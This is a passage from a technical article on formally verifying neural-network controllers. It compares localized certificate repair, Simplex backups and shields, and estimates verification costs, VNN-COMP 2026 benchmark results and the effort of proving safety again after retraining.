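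Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one at a time, to each of four simulated tasks. They compared the repair with training a new controller and certificate for the whole state space, with a two-hour limit.

| Task | Repair for first obstacle | Repair for each later obstacle | Training everything again |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 14–15 s | 1,516 s for the first, then no result |
| B2 | 50 s | 11–54 s | 1,310 s for the first, then no result |
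| Mountain car | 322 s | 28–29 s | 1,114 s for the first, then no result |
| Pendulum | 932 s | 83–86 s | No result |

The repair succeeded for all 20 obstacles, with a median time of 29 seconds, and needed only its first step for 15 of them. Retraining everything succeeded for three. Lv and colleagues report that the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, but this is the mean of only those three cases (22, 26 and 3.5 times), so the difference in success rate is more convincing.

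Working locally explains part of the gain. Training from scratch only inside the box took 173 to 715 seconds and also succeeded for all 20 obstacles. In the three cases where full retraining worked, local training was between six and seven times faster. Reusing an old certificate made the 15 easiest repairs another 8 to 23 times faster. The study tested full retraining only from scratch; starting from the old networks would have been a fairer comparison.

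The size of the box also matters. At 60% of the default margin, every method failed on all four tasks, presumably because the controller had too little room to steer around the obstacle. At 140%, the first step always failed, and two tasks needed new training. After five repairs, the controllers' reward was on average 16.2% lower than that of the original controllers. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the obstacle is in the way.

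Lv and colleagues also compared their method with a shield over 200 runs. With three obstacles in B1, the repairs took 96 seconds in total, while the shield's checks and interventions took 573 seconds. The shield would do better if the obstacles soon disappeared.

The guarantee assumes that the robot detects the obstacle's full extent and that the model of its motion is exact. The guarantee is also less certain with several obstacles. The proof treats crossings into earlier repair regions as already checked, but those checks covered only the states reachable at the time. A later repair can change the controller and send the robot into an older region from a new direction. Engineers should therefore repeat the crossing checks for all regions after each repair. The method also may not scale to large systems. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and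 the mountain car and the pendulum each have only two.

### The older Simplex design

The Simplex architecture is an older answer to the same problem. It combines an unverified controller, which normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified backup. A switch transfers control to the backup before the system reaches a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe.

In the cruise-control example, the backup could be full braking. The switch checks whether the car would still have enough room to brake after the network's next action. If not, the backup takes over. A shield would replace only that action with a permitted one, whereas a Simplex backup usually keeps control until the danger has passed.

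Simplex needs no proof about the network, so engineers can retrain it or make it as large as they like. But they have to design and verify a backup for every situation the system can get into. A cautious backup also makes the switch intervene early, even when the network would have handled the situation well.

The runtime monitor still needs a backup, because a warning is useless if nothing can act on it. The monitor can serve as the switch in a Simplex system, where a valid certificate may let the network keep control closer to the border than a switch based only on predicted reachable states would allow. This advantage depends on the certificate covering the controller's actual choices, and Henzinger and colleagues leave open whether it does.

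Localized repair also needs a backup, at least temporarily. After the robot detects a new obstacle, it has no valid certificate near it until the repair succeeds, so it has to stop or stay away. This wait lasted between 11 seconds and 15 minutes in the tests. Afterward, the robot can pass the obstacle without switching to a backup. A Simplex system avoids the wait only if its backup is still safe with the new obstacle present. If engineers verified the backup for the old surroundings, they may have to verify it again.

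## When a one-time proof is worth its cost

A runtime check uses computing time at every step, while an offline proof runs once. Afterwards, the system only needs to check whether its state is in a region where the proof succeeded. But the proof can take hours or days, and engineers lose much of that work when they retrain the network.

### Boxes, queries and repeats

The offline computing time is roughly the number of boxes times the average time per query, multiplied by how many times engineers have to redo the proof.

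The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each input's range into ten cells gives $10^5$ boxes for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network and $10^{11}$ for the eleven distances of FEARL's LiDAR. Reluplex averaged 20 milliseconds per query in Julian and Kochenderfer's altitude proof. At that rate, one query per box would take 33 minutes for ACAS Xu and 63 years for the LiDAR.

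Adaptive splitting avoids most of these boxes, but it still has to cover the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Halving every side of an undecided box produces $2^d$ smaller boxes for $d$ inputs. About half of them stay undecided, because the undecided band becomes half as thick, so the number of undecided boxes grows by a factor of about $2^{d-1}$ per round. For one input the factor is 1, which is why the example in the first section always had three undecided intervals. For five inputs it is 16, and for eleven it is 1,024. At a resolution of ten cells per axis, a boundary that crosses the whole eleven-input domain passes through roughly $10^{10}$ cells, and checking them would still take over six years.

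The growth is slower if the boundary depends on only a few inputs, since the program can leave the others unsplit. This may partly explain why FEARL processed its eleven-ray domain in under an hour, although it also relied on samples instead of proofs.

Some of the time per query is overhead unrelated to the network. Ladner and colleagues ran each competing tool on a trivial network and measured times from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. α,β-CROWN takes 5.6 seconds, so restarting it for each of 100,000 boxes would waste six and a half days. Loading the network once and sending the boxes in batches would avoid these restarts. The competition doesn't test this yet, but the organisers list a batch mode among their ideas for future years.

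Another way to save time is to shrink the network. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) remove neurons whose outputs barely change within a box. Suppose three neurons always output between 0.98 and 1 there and feed into the next unit with weights 2, −1 and 3. Together they contribute between 3.90 and 4.02. The program deletes all three and adds that interval to the next unit's constant term. The smaller network's possible outputs then include all those of the original, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. If the proof fails, the added interval may be the cause, and the program has to try again with less merging. Ladner and Althoff report that verification time falls roughly in line with the number of neurons. Each reduction is valid only for the box it was computed on, so every box in a partition needs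 its own, but smaller boxes also leave more neurons nearly constant.

### Why extra inputs cost more than extra neurons

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues needs one network input for every variable in the logic puzzle, so it doesn't show what happens when the network grows but the number of inputs stays fixed. Ferlez and Shoukry address that case for two kinds of network in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*.

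The first kind has a single hidden layer. Each of its $n$ ReLUs switches on along a flat boundary, which is a line if there are two inputs and a plane if there are three. Three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so at least one of the eight on/off patterns never occurs. In general, $n$ boundaries cut a space with $d$ dimensions into at most

$$\sum_{k=0}^{d} \binom{n}{k}$$

pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so one linear program per output condition settles it. There is also a known method for listing the pieces without trying every pattern. For a fixed number of inputs, the total running time is therefore polynomial in $n$.

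For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{10}$ pieces instead of $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns. Doubling the number of ReLUs multiplies this by about 32. Going from five inputs to eleven multiplies it by two billion. Polynomial time can still be far too long, since $2 \times 10^{10}$ linear programs at a millisecond each would take over seven months. (The ACAS Xu networks also have six hidden layers, so the result doesn't cover them.)

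The second kind is the two-level lattice network, which computes several linear functions and uses minima and maxima to select one of them. Its boundaries lie where two of these functions are equal. A network with 64 functions has at most 2,016 such boundaries, which divide a two-dimensional input space into at most about two million pieces.

These results measure difficulty by the number of neurons, not by the complexity of the function the network computes. Some deep networks have exponentially many linear pieces for their size, so rewriting one as a two-level lattice would make it exponentially larger and no easier to verify. For an engineer, removing inputs is a better first step than shrinking the network. FEARL's safety module has only two layers of 32 units but up to 131 inputs, and the number of inputs matters more.

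### What verifiers managed in 2026

The 2026 competition gives a good idea of how much computation a single query now takes. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the 3,373 instances in the main set. The table lists some of the benchmarks closest to control, with two image benchmarks for comparison.

| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
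| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 3 |
| Safety certificates over a whole state space | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| Lyapunov conditions for a drone | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | 2 |
| Aircraft taxiing by camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 | 32 | 5 |
| Sentence classifiers | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 2 |
| Image classifier VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 1 |
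| Image classifiers, CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 | None |

Ladner and colleagues note that the original verification times for ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs never finished. In 2026, the time limit was 116 seconds, and the three tools that solved everything usually needed only a few seconds.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The Lyapunov benchmark has the smallest network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and a tool called Vibecheck could prove any of its 68 true properties. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, so its tool had an advantage. VGG-16 has half a million times as many parameters, yet four tools each proved at least 15 of its 18 properties. The VGG-16 properties concern small changes to one image, while the Lyapunov conditions cover wide regions of the state space, as controller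 certification usually does.

An engineer who wants a second verifier now has a better choice in Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 instances solved and no incorrect results on the main set. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

The field's rate of improvement is harder to measure. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. A year later, there were 11 teams and 24 benchmarks. Participants vote on which benchmarks enter that track, so the larger number suggests that they now consider more problems within reach. But the two years' totals don't measure the same thing, and the organisers want to add benchmarks for tracking progress.

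### What each step still costs

The proof reduces the cost of running the system but doesn't eliminate it. Let one evaluation of the bare network cost 1. If the membership test costs $m$, the shield costs $s$, and the system spends a share $p$ of its steps in the uncertified region, the average step costs

$$1 + m + p\,s.$$

A permanent shield needs no membership test, so every step takes $1 + s$ units of computation. Partial shielding therefore takes less computation on average when $p < 1 - m/s$. If the membership test takes as much computation as the shield, partial shielding never saves any.

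Corsi and colleagues published enough measurements to estimate $m$ for their ten policies. For the first policy, the permanent shield made episodes take 40 times as long to compute, so $s$ is 39. With the shield active on 28.6% of steps, episodes took 14.1 times as long, which leaves $14.1 - 1 - 0.286 \times 39 \approx 1.9$ for the membership test.

| Task and policy | $s$ | $p$ | Measured total | Implied $m$ |
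|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, 12 | 39.0 | 28.6% | 14.1 | 1.9 |
| Particle World, 66 | 31.5 | 32.4% | 13.1 | 1.9 |
| Particle World, 239 | 35.3 | 44.5% | 21.5 | 4.8 |
| Particle World, 251 | 30.1 | 37.6% | 13.2 | 0.9 |
| Particle World, 258 | 34.5 | 33.8% | 13.9 | 1.2 |
| Mapless Navigation, 104 | 3.8 | 61.7% | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| Mapless Navigation, 225 | 3.4 | 53.1% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Mapless Navigation, 239 | 3.5 | 2.1% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
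| Mapless Navigation, 243 | 3.5 | 1.3% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Mapless Navigation, 310 | 3.6 | 3.4% | 1.5 | 0.4 |

These estimates are rough because the published totals compare whole episodes, and a shielded episode may need more steps than an unshielded one. Policy 239 in Particle World seems to have an unusually slow membership test, but if partial shielding made its episodes just 16% longer, its $m$ would be 1.9, like that of the first two policies.

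The model also shows which improvements would help most. For the first policy in Particle World, the shield accounts for 11.2 of the 14.1 units, so enlarging the certified region would help most. Reducing $p$ by one percentage point saves 0.39 units. For policy 239 in Mapless Navigation, the shield accounts for less than 0.1 units and the membership test for 0.7, so a quicker test would speed up the robot more than certifying the rest of the domain.

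Clustering the unsafe boxes lowers $m$ but raises $p$. According to the model, with $s = 39$, a coarser clustering that saves 0.5 units on the test is worthwhile only if it raises $p$ by less than 1.3 percentage points.

### How many episodes repay the proof

In Particle World, a permanent shield and a partial one give the same safety guarantee, so the proof pays for itself only through faster running. If the offline work takes $C$ seconds and a bare episode takes $T$ seconds to compute, the proof has paid for itself after

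$$N = \frac{C}{T\,(s - m - p\,s)}$$

episodes. For the first policy, splitting, verification, clustering and building the shield took about 5,450 seconds in total. Each episode saves $40 - 14.1 = 25.9$ times the duration of a bare episode. If a bare episode takes 0.1 seconds, which is an assumed figure, that is 2.59 seconds per episode, and the proof pays for itself after some 2,100 episodes.

The number of episodes needed to break even depends on the assumed value of $T$, but for this policy the proof always breaks even once the permanent shield would have used about 2.3 hours of computing time. The other four policies took longer to verify and saved less, so they would need between 3,900 and 5,700 episodes at the same $T$.

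This calculation treats all seconds as equal, but Corsi and colleagues ran the offline work on a cluster with 160 processors and the policies on a laptop. If the cluster was fully busy during the 1.44 hours of verification, the proof used 230 processor-hours. It would then break even after about 320,000 episodes, or 15 days of continuous computing with the permanent shield. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, since some processors usually sit idle while the last few queries finish. A second on a robot's processor may also be worth much more than a second on a cluster, because an operator can't simply rent more processors for the robot.

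Using a fleet changes the result more than any of these details. Robots with the same network share one proof, so a hundred of them together reach 2,100 episodes after running 21 each.

### The slowest step gets slower

A robot often has to choose each action before a fixed deadline, and then the slowest step matters, not the average. A step in the uncertified region takes $1 + m + s$ units, more than the $1 + s$ it takes with a permanent shield. For the first policy, that is 41.9 units instead of 40.

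If a shield is too slow for a hard deadline, a partial proof doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the network takes 0.3 milliseconds and the deadline is 10 milliseconds. A permanent shield needs 12 milliseconds and always misses the deadline. Partial shielding averages 4.2 milliseconds, but it takes 12.6 in the uncertified region and misses the deadline on 28.6% of steps. The network may be choosing an unsafe action on those steps, so a late answer is most dangerous there. Running the membership test at the same time as the network would save at most a third of a millisecond, which isn't enough to meet the deadline.

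Cutting the processor's average work to a third still saves energy on a battery-powered robot and frees time for mapping or planning, as long as those tasks can wait whenever the shield runs. If the shield is stricter than the rule it enforces, partial shielding also leaves more of the network's actions unchanged.

The best solution to the deadline problem is to replace the shield with a fallback that takes a short, fixed time, such as a table lookup or a command to brake. The worst step then takes $1 + m$ plus that short time. This depends on the certificate, because without a certified region, a fallback that never examines the network's action would have to control the robot all the time.

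A crude fallback is acceptable only if the robot rarely needs it. A robot that brakes on 2% of its steps might still do its job, but one that brakes on 29% probably would not. Braking can also trap the robot. If it stops next to a wall, in a state outside the certified region, the fallback will keep it there forever. The fallback therefore has to bring the robot back into the certified region, and showing that it does requires a separate proof about the closed-loop system.

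### Proving again after a change

After retraining, it is hard to predict how long a new proof will take. Even among the five Particle World policies, one took 57% longer to verify than another.

Engineers can first run the new network on the stored counterexamples. Wherever it makes the same mistake, the box stays refuted and needs no query. In Particle World, this check takes one network evaluation for each of the roughly 60,000 unsafe boxes.

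They can also reuse the old splits and go directly to the final boxes. If every split cuts a box in two, a partition with $L$ final boxes took $2L - 1$ queries to build, so skipping the intermediate boxes saves just under half of the queries. The share of time saved may be larger, because the large boxes often take longest. However, some of the old splits will be in the wrong place for the new network.

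Stored margins can save much more. At a width of 1/16, interval bounds certified five intervals for the one-input controller in the first section, with lower bounds of 0.0125, 0.075, 0.075, 0.2 and 0.2. If retraining changes the output by at most 0.05 at any input, four of the five bounds stay positive after subtracting 0.05, so those intervals remain certified without a new query. Only the interval from 0.375 to 0.4375 needs another check, and 56.25% of the domain stays certified in the meantime.

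The difficulty is to prove that the output changes by at most 0.05. This is easy if engineers retrain only the last layer. If hidden unit $i$ never exceeds $h_i$ in the box, its weight changes by $\Delta w_i$ and the constant term changes by $\Delta b$, the output can't change by more than

$$\sum_i |\Delta w_i|\,h_i + |\Delta b|.$$

The verifier has usually computed the values $h_i$ already. If earlier layers change too, the tool has to bound the difference between two networks, which requires a separate verification query.

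Verifiers are beginning to support such comparisons. The competition's new specification format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties of several networks at once. One new benchmark, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", is available only in this format. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published a description of it, but its name suggests that it compares networks with the same structure. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, and three other tools settled between 32 and 40. NNV, another competing tool, can analyse a network whose weights may vary within given limits. Such a proof would cover every retrained network that stays within those limits. But ordinary retraining changes most of the weights, and the bounds may become too loose to prove anything.

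Changing the rule often takes less work than changing the network. If engineers relax the rule, every certified box remains certified. If they tighten it, every counterexample remains valid, so only the certified boxes need another check. That check may not require the verifier. Julian and Kochenderfer's cell method stores the advisories that the network can issue in each cell, so a program can compare them with a new rule about advisories. Ladner and Althoff also describe cases in which a reduced network remains usable after the specification changes. The shield is quick to replace, since building it took under three seconds in Particle World.

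If the only change is a new obstacle, localized repair may be enough. For other changes, engineers can run the new network under a permanent shield until the proof is ready, provided the shield is fast enough. The robot is slower in the meantime but just as safe. Whether a new proof is worth the wait depends on how often the network changes. A single robot that completes 1,000 episodes a day needs about two days to save as much time as the quickest Particle World proof takes, so if the network is retrained daily, it is better to keep the permanent shield. Ten such robots sharing one network would save that much time in about five hours.
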